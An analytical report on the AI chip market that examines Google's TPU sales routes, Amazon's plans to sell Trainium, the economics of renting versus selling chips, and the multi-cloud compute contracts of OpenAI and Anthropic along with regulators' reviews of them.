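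The buyer takes control of the hardware on delivery, but Google decides who can buy and how many chips they get, and buyers depend on it for software. In late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, Google had not published the source code for its TPU compiler, for the software that runs compiled programs on the chips, or for training across several groups of TPUs. An outside engineer who hit a fault in any of these had to wait for Google to fix it. Google's own engineers also used better tools than Google gave its customers. This mattered little to Anthropic, which had former Google compiler specialists, but a good deal to smaller firms.

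Google loses some control over the user when it sells a system instead of renting it. In Google Cloud, it can measure a customer's usage and cut the customer off. Once the machines are in someone else's building, the operator there presumably sees the usage. Google can then do little more than withhold support, repairs or updates, so it is best able to refuse a customer before the sale.

### How many new sellers each route creates

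Kurian told investors in September that Google makes money from TPU systems by renting them out, selling them directly and supplying the Blackstone venture. Hosting by a partner such as Fluidstack differs from an ordinary sale because one company owns the chips and another looks after them. The effects of a sale also depend on whether the buyer uses the chips or rents them out.

| Route | Who runs the machines | Who decides which customers use them | New independent sellers |
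|---|---|---|---|
| Rental in Google Cloud | Google | Google | None |
| Hosting by a partner (Fluidstack) | Fluidstack, in a landlord's building | Settled in advance: one named tenant | None so far |
| Joint venture (Crux AI) | Crux AI | Crux AI | One, partly owned by Google |
| Sale to a company for its own use | The buyer or its contractor | The buyer is the user | None |
| Supply to another cloud (Oracle) | Oracle | Oracle | One |

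These routes therefore add two sellers, and both open in 2027. Until one of them does, TPUs don't have multi-cloud availability.

Crux is only a partial competitor to Google Cloud. It can set its own prices and choose its own tenants, but Google part-owns it and supplies its chips, software and services. A customer unhappy with Google's prices could get a quote from Crux, but what Google charges Crux would limit how low that quote could go.

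Oracle is more independent. It will provide the power, cooling and data-centre network for its TPUs, though the announcement leaves open who will own the chips. On the same day it expanded its Nvidia orders to "multi-gigawatt scale", according to Nellis in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*. Oracle also plans to use its own networking chips in place of some of Nvidia's. Nvidia evidently still sells to a customer of that size after the customer takes on rival chips. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for investment and guarantees can't assume the same treatment.

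### A hundred customers and a limited number of contracts

Kurian said in October that Google Cloud had over "100 significant TPU customers". In November Google put the number at nearly 100, including AI labs, trading firms and retailers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*. Yet in its second-quarter filing, Alphabet reported only "a limited number of agreements" to supply TPU systems.

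The statements are consistent because they describe different groups. Kurian's hundred customers start by renting on Google Cloud. Pichai has named some of them, including the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Alphabet's limited number of agreements are with buyers of systems, and Kurian hopes that more renters will become buyers as their use grows. Anthropic is in both groups.

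The filing describes the buyers as customers who "require or provide" infrastructure on their own premises. A company that provides infrastructure may well rent it to others, so one contract could eventually serve many users.

Neither number measures how many chips each customer has. Meta and a trading firm that rents a few dozen TPUs would each count as one customer. Google hasn't defined a "significant" customer, which may be why the total was over 100 in October and nearly 100 in November.

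### Who gains

If Crux and Oracle open on schedule, three clouds will offer TPUs in 2027, and Oracle's existing customers will be able to use the chip without moving to Google. TPUs are also getting easier to use, since Google released a tool in October that runs programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, on them. Even Boroditsky of Nebius thinks better software will make it hard for any one brand of chip to stay entrenched.

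The contracts so far favour very large customers. In early December, Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux for five years, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site relaying a Bloomberg report. The two companies were still negotiating. If they sign, Meta will take three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans for 2027. The remaining 125 megawatts would equal about 4% of the TPU sales Morgan Stanley forecasts for that year.

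Like CoreWeave, Crux borrows against its customer contracts, so it has a reason to prefer such tenants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*, it has a $22 billion loan secured by those contracts and its chips, and has asked banks to raise it to as much as $29 billion before any of the capacity is running.

Google has a similar incentive. It must pay its manufacturers well before its customers pay, and Ashkenazi told investors that unsold TPU systems were using up cash. Firm orders from a few big buyers reduce the risk of being left with unsold machines.

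Large customers can also benefit from TPUs without using them. Patel and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it deployed any TPUs. In their account, Nvidia would rather invest in a leading AI developer than cut prices or lose the business. The percentage is SemiAnalysis's own estimate. The mechanism is plausible, but it only works for customers large enough that Nvidia worries about losing them, so a start-up renting 500 GPUs could threaten to switch and get nothing.

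Meta doesn't need GPUs for the jobs it runs on TPUs, which might leave more GPUs for smaller customers. But in the same month as its TPU rental, Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs. The extra TPUs have probably slowed the growth of Meta's demand for GPUs without freeing many for anyone else.

The sales could even make it harder for small Google Cloud customers to get TPUs. In late 2025 Google's main constraint was buildings and power, so placing TPUs in other companies' data centres allowed more of them to be used. By July 2026 the chips themselves were scarce enough that investors asked Pichai how Google divided them up. He said the first priority was what Google needed to develop its own frontier models, and Ashkenazi said Google would rely on other companies' capacity until it had built more. Google still keeps most of its TPUs to use or rent out, but while they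 are scarce, each system it sells is one that Google Cloud can't rent out by the hour.

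## Amazon's Trainium and the choice between renting and selling chips

Amazon is more than a year behind Google in selling its own AI chips to outsiders. So far customers have been able to use Trainium only through AWS, according to Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips*. Amazon reported that AWS received over 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026, and more than half of them were Trainium.

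### From "quite possible" to late 2027

Amazon quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as writing in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that the company earned money from its chips only by renting out machines that contain them, but that demand was so strong that it was "quite possible" it would sell racks to other companies in the future. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that he spoke of a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside AWS on the second-quarter results call. On 29 October he told analysts that customers kept asking for this and that Amazon intended to do it in late 2027.

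This is a statement of intention with a rough date. Amazon has not published prices or a way to order, as Infobae points out, and it is unclear which chip it will sell first. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) took Jassy to mean Trainium3, the current generation. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg feature, also includes the next generation, Trainium4. AWS expects its first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, so it could have both to sell by then.

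Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build, and checking that it works with different networking equipment. Amazon has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to work out a sales strategy. It plans to sell complete systems first, because most large customers want equipment they can use straight away, according to 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜要搶AI晶片生意 規模上看千億美元 台積電供貨成關鍵*. Trainium4's support for Nvidia's fast links should make it easier to fit into racks that other companies use. Even so, the Gartner analyst Gaurav Gupta expects selling into other companies' data centres to be a huge challenge, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*.

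A reorganisation in December 2025 made outside sales easier to pursue. Amazon moved Annapurna Labs, its chip design group, under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to AWS's chief executive. Xie and colleagues say the group now has its own profit and loss account. It can therefore gain from selling chips to any buyer, even though AWS gains only from the chips it keeps.

### One manufacturer and a yearly limit

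On the October call, Jassy explained why selling chips leaves AWS with fewer to rent out. The companies that design advanced chips all rely on the same manufacturer, which has limited annual capacity and gives each company an allocation. Amazon has to divide its share between outside buyers and AWS, and Jassy expects to review the split about once a year.

TSMC makes Trainium, and DeSantis has called its capacity one of the main obstacles to selling the chips. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, also linked the decision to sell to TSMC's capacity. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, but extra money buys more chips only if TSMC can make them.

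Jassy says that a sale brings in revenue as soon as the chip leaves Amazon's stock, but that renting eventually brings in more revenue and cash because Amazon collects rent on the chip for five or six years. He thinks only two companies, presumably Amazon and Google though he didn't name them, have both a large cloud business and a chip good enough to sell. Nvidia has no cloud business on that scale, so it gives up little or no rent when it sells a GPU to Microsoft or CoreWeave. This is one reason merchant chips reach many more clouds than in-house chips do.

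The timing of revenue also explains why Amazon gives two different sizes for its chip business. In April its annual run rate, meaning a year's revenue at the current pace, was over $20 billion, including Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors and its Nitro network cards. Jassy said the figure would be about $50 billion if Amazon sold the year's chips to AWS and other companies. The larger figure includes the full price of each chip in the year Amazon makes it, while the smaller one includes only a year's rent. The gap therefore doesn't show that selling earns more than twice as much as renting.

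TechSpot reports that the business could reach $100 billion by the time the first chips ship if it keeps doubling each year. That projection starts from the same hypothetical $50 billion, which includes chips that Amazon would be selling to itself.

### How long a rented chip takes to earn its price

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000 up front, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. Amazon may charge something quite different, but we can use the middle of that range, $22,500, as the sale price. If AWS rented the chip out for $2 an hour, an assumed rate and not its actual price, the rent would equal the sale price after 11,250 hours, or about 15 months of continuous use. At $3 an hour it would take about 10 months, and at $1.50 almost 21.

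These figures make renting look better than it is, because AWS must also pay for power, buildings and staff while the chip runs. If those cost $0.70 an hour, which is also an assumption, AWS keeps $1.30 an hour and needs about 17,300 hours, or just under two years, to match a sale. The cost of making the chip doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same whether Amazon sells the chip or rents it out.

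Rents also tend to fall as newer chips arrive. The guaranteed rents in SemiAnalysis's example of an Nvidia backstop are consistent with a decline of about 18% a year. The table compares a steady rent with one that falls by 20% a year, after running costs.

| Years in service | Total earned, rent steady at $2 | Total earned, rent falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,400 | $11,400 |
| 2 | $22,800 | $19,300 |
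| 3 | $34,200 | $24,400 |
| 4 | $45,600 | $27,200 |
| 5 | $56,900 | $28,200 |

If the rent stays steady, AWS earns two and a half times the sale price in five years. If the rent falls, its rental income passes the sale price only in the third year and ends up about 25% higher. Most of that lead disappears if Amazon could earn 10% a year by investing the sale money, since the rental income would then be worth about $24,400 today.

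Renting therefore brings in more in both cases, as Jassy claims, but by very different margins. GPU rents rose in 2026, so the steady case may be the better guide for now. Amazon would be betting that rents stay high for most of the chip's life.

### When a cloud company would sell

A cloud company has more reason to sell a chip when it has nowhere to install it. In the falling-rent case, a chip that waited six months for a building with power would miss its highest-earning months and lose about $5,700. Its five-year total would drop to around $22,500, the same as the sale price. Google was in roughly this position in late 2025, when it had too few powered buildings for its TPUs.

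AWS seems to have less trouble with buildings. Jassy told analysts that customers take new AI capacity almost as soon as AWS installs it, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. AWS has also cut the time between signing a lease and having a site ready from about 30 months to about 12, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*. Opening its own sites faster reduces what AWS gains from putting chips in other companies' data centers.

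Cash is a stronger reason to sell. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. An outside buyer would supply the building and power itself and pay Amazon much sooner than cloud customers do. Jassy says Amazon can afford its spending plans, so it probably would not sell chips for the cash alone.

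A high enough price would also justify selling. In the steady-rent case, Amazon would need about $57,000 for a chip to match five years of rental income, which is more than SemiAnalysis's figure for a GB200. Few buyers would pay that. SemiAnalysis puts Trainium3's cost advantage over the GB200 at only about 14% after accounting for running costs and real-world performance.

Xie and colleagues are more optimistic about Amazon's prospects. They argue that other chip sellers charge such large markups that Amazon can undercut them, and they report that Trainium3 gave better performance per dollar than the newer GB300 in SemiAnalysis's inference tests. Amazon could then charge well above its costs and still offer a better deal, at least to customers whose workloads suit the chip.

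Who buys Trainium matters as much to Amazon as the price. Jassy wrote in April that AI customers also buy many other AWS services and want to run AI close to their data. If a rival cloud offered Trainium, a customer could move its storage and databases there too, and AWS would lose that business as well as the chip rental. Selling to a bank that insists on keeping its computers in its own building costs Amazon less, because the bank was never going to bring all of that business to AWS.

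Amazon will therefore probably sell Trainium first to companies that want it for their own use. Google did the same, announcing sales to selected customers about six months before its agreement with Oracle. Selling to a rival cloud would make sense if Amazon had more chips than AWS could house or rent out, or if the rival's customers would never have come to AWS. Trainium won't be available on multiple clouds until another cloud buys it and rents it out, however many racks Amazon sells.

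### What AWS has left for new customers

AWS described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed" in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. By April 2026, Trainium2 had largely sold out, and Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of the year, was nearly fully subscribed. Jassy said on that month's results call that customers had also reserved "much of" Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability.

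Amazon hasn't published the percentages behind these descriptions, but in April it said customers had committed to spend over $225 billion on Trainium. It singles out OpenAI and Anthropic as having made very large commitments. In October Jassy said commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than twentyfold in a year, so the chips were probably no easier to get by then.

New customers must compete for the capacity that is not already reserved. Amazon and a few large customers use most of the Trainium chips installed so far, according to iDNES.cz. Some smaller customers do get access. Odyssey, a start-up that builds simulations for training robots and other machines, used Trainium3 to train its latest model. Its chief executive said at re:Invent, Amazon's own event, that the chip gave 3.5 times the performance per dollar. Amazon also offers discounts to attract a wider range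 of customers, and has won over Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq.

Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, got one of its models running on Trainium within a few months but still does most of its work on Nvidia chips. It is waiting for more Trainium chips before it moves anything else. For such a company, the software is good enough to start with, but a shortage of chips limits further use.

AWS can choose to protect smaller customers. Jassy wrote in April that two large customers had asked to buy all of its Graviton capacity for 2026, and that AWS turned them down because other customers needed it. Nearly all of AWS's biggest customers already use Graviton, so refusing was easy. A few very large early contracts helped Amazon establish Trainium, and they now leave less capacity for other customers.

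Far more companies use Trainium indirectly, through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Bedrock has over 125,000 customers and runs most of its inference on Trainium. Its customers can use a model without reserving chips, but a company that wants to train a large model of its own design still needs a cluster.

Any chips Amazon sold to outside buyers would come out of the same supply that AWS rents out. If Amazon received a million Trainium chips in a year and sold 100,000 of them at $22,500 each, it would take in $2.25 billion at once, and AWS would have 10% fewer new chips to rent out. Large customers have already reserved most of the supply, so customers without contracts would bear most of the cut.

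Trainium4 may ease the shortage for smaller customers. If the big AI labs move their work to it in late 2027, they could free up Trainium3 machines for others to rent, unless their contracts keep them paying for the older chips too. But Amazon plans to start selling Trainium at the same time, so AWS's smaller customers may have to compete with outside buyers for the same chips.

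## OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of several clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved much of Amazon's Trainium supply and have also signed large contracts with Amazon's competitors. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter article that totals publicly disclosed contracts, no other buyer of AI computing has committed nearly as much money as either of them. Because both developers rent nearly all their chips, these contracts determine what they can train and how many users they can serve.

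OpenAI spent years tied to one cloud company, while Anthropic has had both Google and Amazon as investors and suppliers since 2023.

### How OpenAI left Microsoft's exclusive supply

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The deal made Azure the only cloud OpenAI could run on and kept other cloud companies from selling OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft could therefore block other suppliers. When OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres in 2024, it did so as an extension of Azure, with Microsoft as a party to the agreement. In return for this exclusivity, OpenAI, then a small research lab, got money and computing capacity on a scale few other companies could have offered.

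OpenAI's computing needs eventually outgrew what Microsoft could supply. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. At the same time, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity first, and could buy it from Oracle or another provider if Microsoft declined.

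A right of first refusal can discourage other sellers even when its holder never uses it. A cloud company that spends months planning a site for OpenAI might lose the contract to Microsoft at the last moment, so it has less reason to make a good offer. The effect on OpenAI seems to have been small, since OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave within two months and reached agreements with Oracle and Google later that year.

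Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing purchases ended with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so OpenAI could now buy computing from anyone. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft now held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. Six days later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with AWS.

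OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, remained exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud, except for US national security customers. The exclusivity was to last until OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and an independent panel confirmed the claim. Products that didn't use the API, such as ChatGPT, could run on any cloud.

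OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft came under strain when Amazon became an investor in OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its AWS contract, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. AWS also became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, an OpenAI platform for businesses. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among corporate customers.

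Under its current terms with Microsoft, dated 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft (2026) says it remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and that new OpenAI products reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, whether or not it reaches artificial general intelligence. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

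Microsoft therefore lost its veto in stages, first over OpenAI's suppliers and then over OpenAI's sales, and it gained something each time. The October agreement brought it a very large order. In April it stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on a disputed definition of artificial general intelligence.

### What OpenAI has signed

The table lists OpenAI's main cloud contracts. "Company-stated" means that OpenAI or the supplier published the figure.

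| Supplier | Size | Chip | Start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion in additional purchases | Not specified | Agreed October 2025 | Company-stated |
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years | Nvidia GPUs at the first site | First racks in mid-2025; most of the spending reportedly from 2027 | Size company-stated; 2027 date press-reported |
| AWS, first contract | $38 billion over seven years | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | November 2025 | Company-stated |
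| AWS, expansion | $100 billion over eight years | 2 gigawatts of Trainium | Agreed February 2026 | Company-stated |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs | Agreed in three parts, March to September 2025 | Company-stated |
| Cerebras | About $20 billion | Cerebras's own chips | Agreed in 2026 | Worked out from AIStockWire's total |
| Google Cloud | No figure at signing | Reportedly Nvidia GPUs, with TPUs only in tests | 2025 | Press-reported |

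Cerebras makes unusually large AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. AIStockWire gives $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras together, and subtracting CoreWeave's announced total leaves about $20 billion for Cerebras. The Trainium figure comes from Jander.

AIStockWire's total for OpenAI is $730.4 billion, the sum of the table's first six rows. That total evidently includes nothing for Google, so the true figure is probably higher. OpenAI has at least six suppliers, but about three-quarters of the counted contract value is with Oracle (about 41%) and Microsoft (about 34%).

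Outsiders know little about how binding these contracts are. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and its suppliers' documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the total. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras are partly cancellable.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's contracts are better documented because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and US law required it to describe its commitments. The amounts below are the company's own figures, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and, for the three big clouds, from the amended filing as described in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

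| Supplier | Chip | Size | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and other AWS chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
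| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs on Azure | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin racks | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
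| AMD | AMD MI450 GPUs | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion on further TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. CoreWeave became a supplier in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's commitments grew while it was preparing to sell shares. Its minimum commitment to Google was $111.1 billion in the confidential draft of the filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). It was $114.5 billion in the public version of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. The minimum commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and has since grown by half.

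Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, so Anthropic can lease them from Broadcom without going through Google Cloud. Special-purpose companies set up by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone borrow money to buy some of the TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Forkast, a small news site. Broadcom has guaranteed lenders part of the chips' value on about $30 billion of this debt, much as Nvidia backs its neoclouds.

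Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash for chip leases, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic gets chips now without spending its cash, but the debt grows until Anthropic repays or converts the notes.

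### Renting from a rival

SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic because it absorbed xAI and its Grok models. After the original Colossus agreement, worth up to $15 billion a year, Anthropic signed further deals through October. Tom's Hardware puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which SpaceX expects to do in December.

Anthropic's whole bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or $3.3 billion a month. The company would soon pay SpaceX alone almost that much each month.

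The first fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This helps Anthropic if demand for its models falls or cheaper chips arrive. But SpaceX could also cancel to take back the GPUs for its own models. Anthropic would then have three months to find replacement capacity, which other customers would probably have booked long before.

SpaceX has a strong reason to keep a rival as a tenant, since it would otherwise lose about $37 billion a year in rent. That would change if another customer offered more or if SpaceX needed the chips for Grok. Google is also a large tenant of SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), even though Google sells TPUs to Anthropic and develops its own competing models.

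For a few months in 2026, Anthropic needed chips faster than any cloud company could install them, and a competitor had them already running.

### Several clouds or several chips

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several suppliers, but until 2026 they did so in different ways. OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia GPUs from several clouds. Anthropic uses three main families of chip (Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium) and has ordered a fourth from AMD.

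A developer that uses only Nvidia chips can move a job from Azure to Oracle without rewriting most of its software. If other clouds have room, it can also ask them to compete on price, and it can restart work there if one cloud has an outage. But it is exposed to anything that affects Nvidia as a whole, such as a price rise, a production fault or a decision to send new chips to other customers.

A developer that uses several chip families is less exposed to Nvidia but does more engineering. Suppose two developers each spend $3 billion a year on chips. One rents only Nvidia GPUs, spending $1 billion at each of three clouds, and the other spends $1 billion each on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. If GPU rents rise by 30% and the contracts come up for renewal, the all-Nvidia developer pays $3.9 billion a year and the mixed one pays $3.3 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because customers switching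 away from GPUs would push up the price of TPUs and Trainium too.

The mixed developer is worse off in an outage, because if its Trainium cloud fails, it can move a job to TPUs only if its engineers have already prepared a version for them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which chip at which cloud. Anthropic says the software took years of investment, lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

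Using several chip families also leaves Anthropic with some dependences. Trainium is available only from AWS. Anthropic gets TPUs through both Google and Broadcom, but Google owns the design. TPUs make up about 43% of the value of the contracts in the table and Nvidia GPUs about 38%, excluding the later TPU capacity. Including that capacity raises the TPU share to just over half. These shares are rough because the contracts mix minimum payments with upper limits, but they show that Anthropic relies on Google's chip more than on any other.

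All three families also depend largely on TSMC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan as a risk. A developer that buys from eight suppliers would probably lose its supply of new chips from all of them if TSMC stopped production.

OpenAI is becoming more like Anthropic. Its Trainium and Cerebras contracts together are worth about $120 billion, or a sixth of its counted total.

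### Obligations that come with the chips

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it spent only $90 billion with AWS by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion.

Spending minimums make switching expensive even for a customer whose software can run on any cloud. Suppose Anthropic expects to spend exactly its $110 billion minimum with AWS, and a rival offers to do $30 billion of that work for $24 billion. Moving the work would raise Anthropic's costs by $24 billion, because it would still owe Amazon the $30 billion. If Anthropic instead needed $140 billion of computing, it could give the extra $30 billion of work to the rival and save $6 billion. A minimum is therefore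 much less of a burden to a company whose needs keep growing than to one whose needs shrink.

Anthropic's needs have been growing quickly, but its commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion it would take in over a year if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Sean notes that Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a bad year. A long slump would be more serious, since the commitments run into the 2030s.

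Some suppliers are also part-owners. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. It will also lend up to $15 billion, in steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic has. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Under both arrangements, Anthropic receives money as it grows and then pays much of it to the same supplier as rent.

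These investors have little formal control. Amazon cannot own more than 12% of Anthropic, and it has no votes and no board seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its non-voting shares as held mainly by strategic business partners. The greater risk, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own AI products first when chips are short. They could also use what they learn about Anthropic's business from its usage to compete with it.

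OpenAI's tie to Microsoft is mostly financial. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, and its stake in OpenAI had slipped to 24%, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). TechCrunch reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. If that share covers sales through other clouds, Microsoft also earns money when a customer buys OpenAI's models from AWS.

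Microsoft also has a lot to lose, because a customer that provides a tenth of its sales has bargaining power. Oracle is in a similar position, since OpenAI accounts for all of the $300 billion that AIStockWire counts for the company.

### Who sells the finished models

Cloud companies also sell their customers' models, which gives them a second kind of influence. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, according to Mint. All three sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to businesses that already use their other services. Until April 2026, businesses could get OpenAI's API only from OpenAI or through Azure. CIO Dive describes that restriction as a significant barrier to OpenAI's reach.

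Anthropic pays fees to the clouds that sell its models. Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, and 66 cents after also paying for marketing and fees to partners such as the clouds. The 19-cent difference includes ordinary advertising, so the clouds' share is smaller than that.

A dispute with one cloud could therefore hurt both Anthropic's supply of chips and its sales, but it would lose only part of each because it has three such partners. OpenAI has moved towards the same position since April, but it gave AWS an exclusive right over Frontier within months of leaving its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, so it evidently accepts such limits when the price is high enough.

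### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they raised on their investor's cloud.

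FTC staff said the deals could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals lack. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a partnership as a merger only if one company gains material influence over another, meaning the ability to shape its policy, and the business meets a size test. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in the UK to qualify and that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

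The CMA took longer to decide on OpenAI. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review. It considered the January 2025 change, which had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. A CMA official stressed that the decision didn't clear the partnership of competition concerns.

Both authorities examined contracts that the companies have since replaced. The exclusivity that worried FTC staff is mostly gone, but the minimum payments are much larger. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, excluding equipment leases. Splitting these commitments among three clouds reduces what any one provider can demand, but doesn't make leaving any of them cheaper for Anthropic.

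### Whether many suppliers brought freedom

OpenAI is freer than it was in 2024. Microsoft can no longer stop it from renting chips elsewhere or selling its models through other clouds, and OpenAI did both within days or months of being allowed to. But it now has less flexibility if its business shrinks, and nobody outside the companies knows how much less, because the cancellation terms are secret.

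Anthropic was never exclusive to one cloud, so it had less lock-in to escape than OpenAI. Adding suppliers mainly gave it more chips when no single supplier could provide enough. It also limits the harm any one supplier can do. If Google kept more TPUs for its own models, Anthropic would still have Trainium and GPUs for much of its work. If Amazon refused to sell Claude, customers could buy it from Azure.

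Depending on several suppliers is safer than depending on one, as long as they don't all fail together. A shortage at TSMC or a collapse in demand for AI would affect all of these contracts at once. If demand collapsed, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers their minimum payments while its revenue fell, and suppliers that own its shares would lose on both the contracts and the shares. Observer estimates that Anthropic can't cancel, or must pay regardless of use, roughly 80% of its obligations. The more flexible contracts are mostly with SpaceX and the neoclouds.

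Anthropic is trying to reduce its reliance on competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the machines inside. The programme would give Anthropic more control over who uses the capacity and who can see its work. But it replaces rental contracts with long leases, so Anthropic would bear more of the risk of empty data centres.

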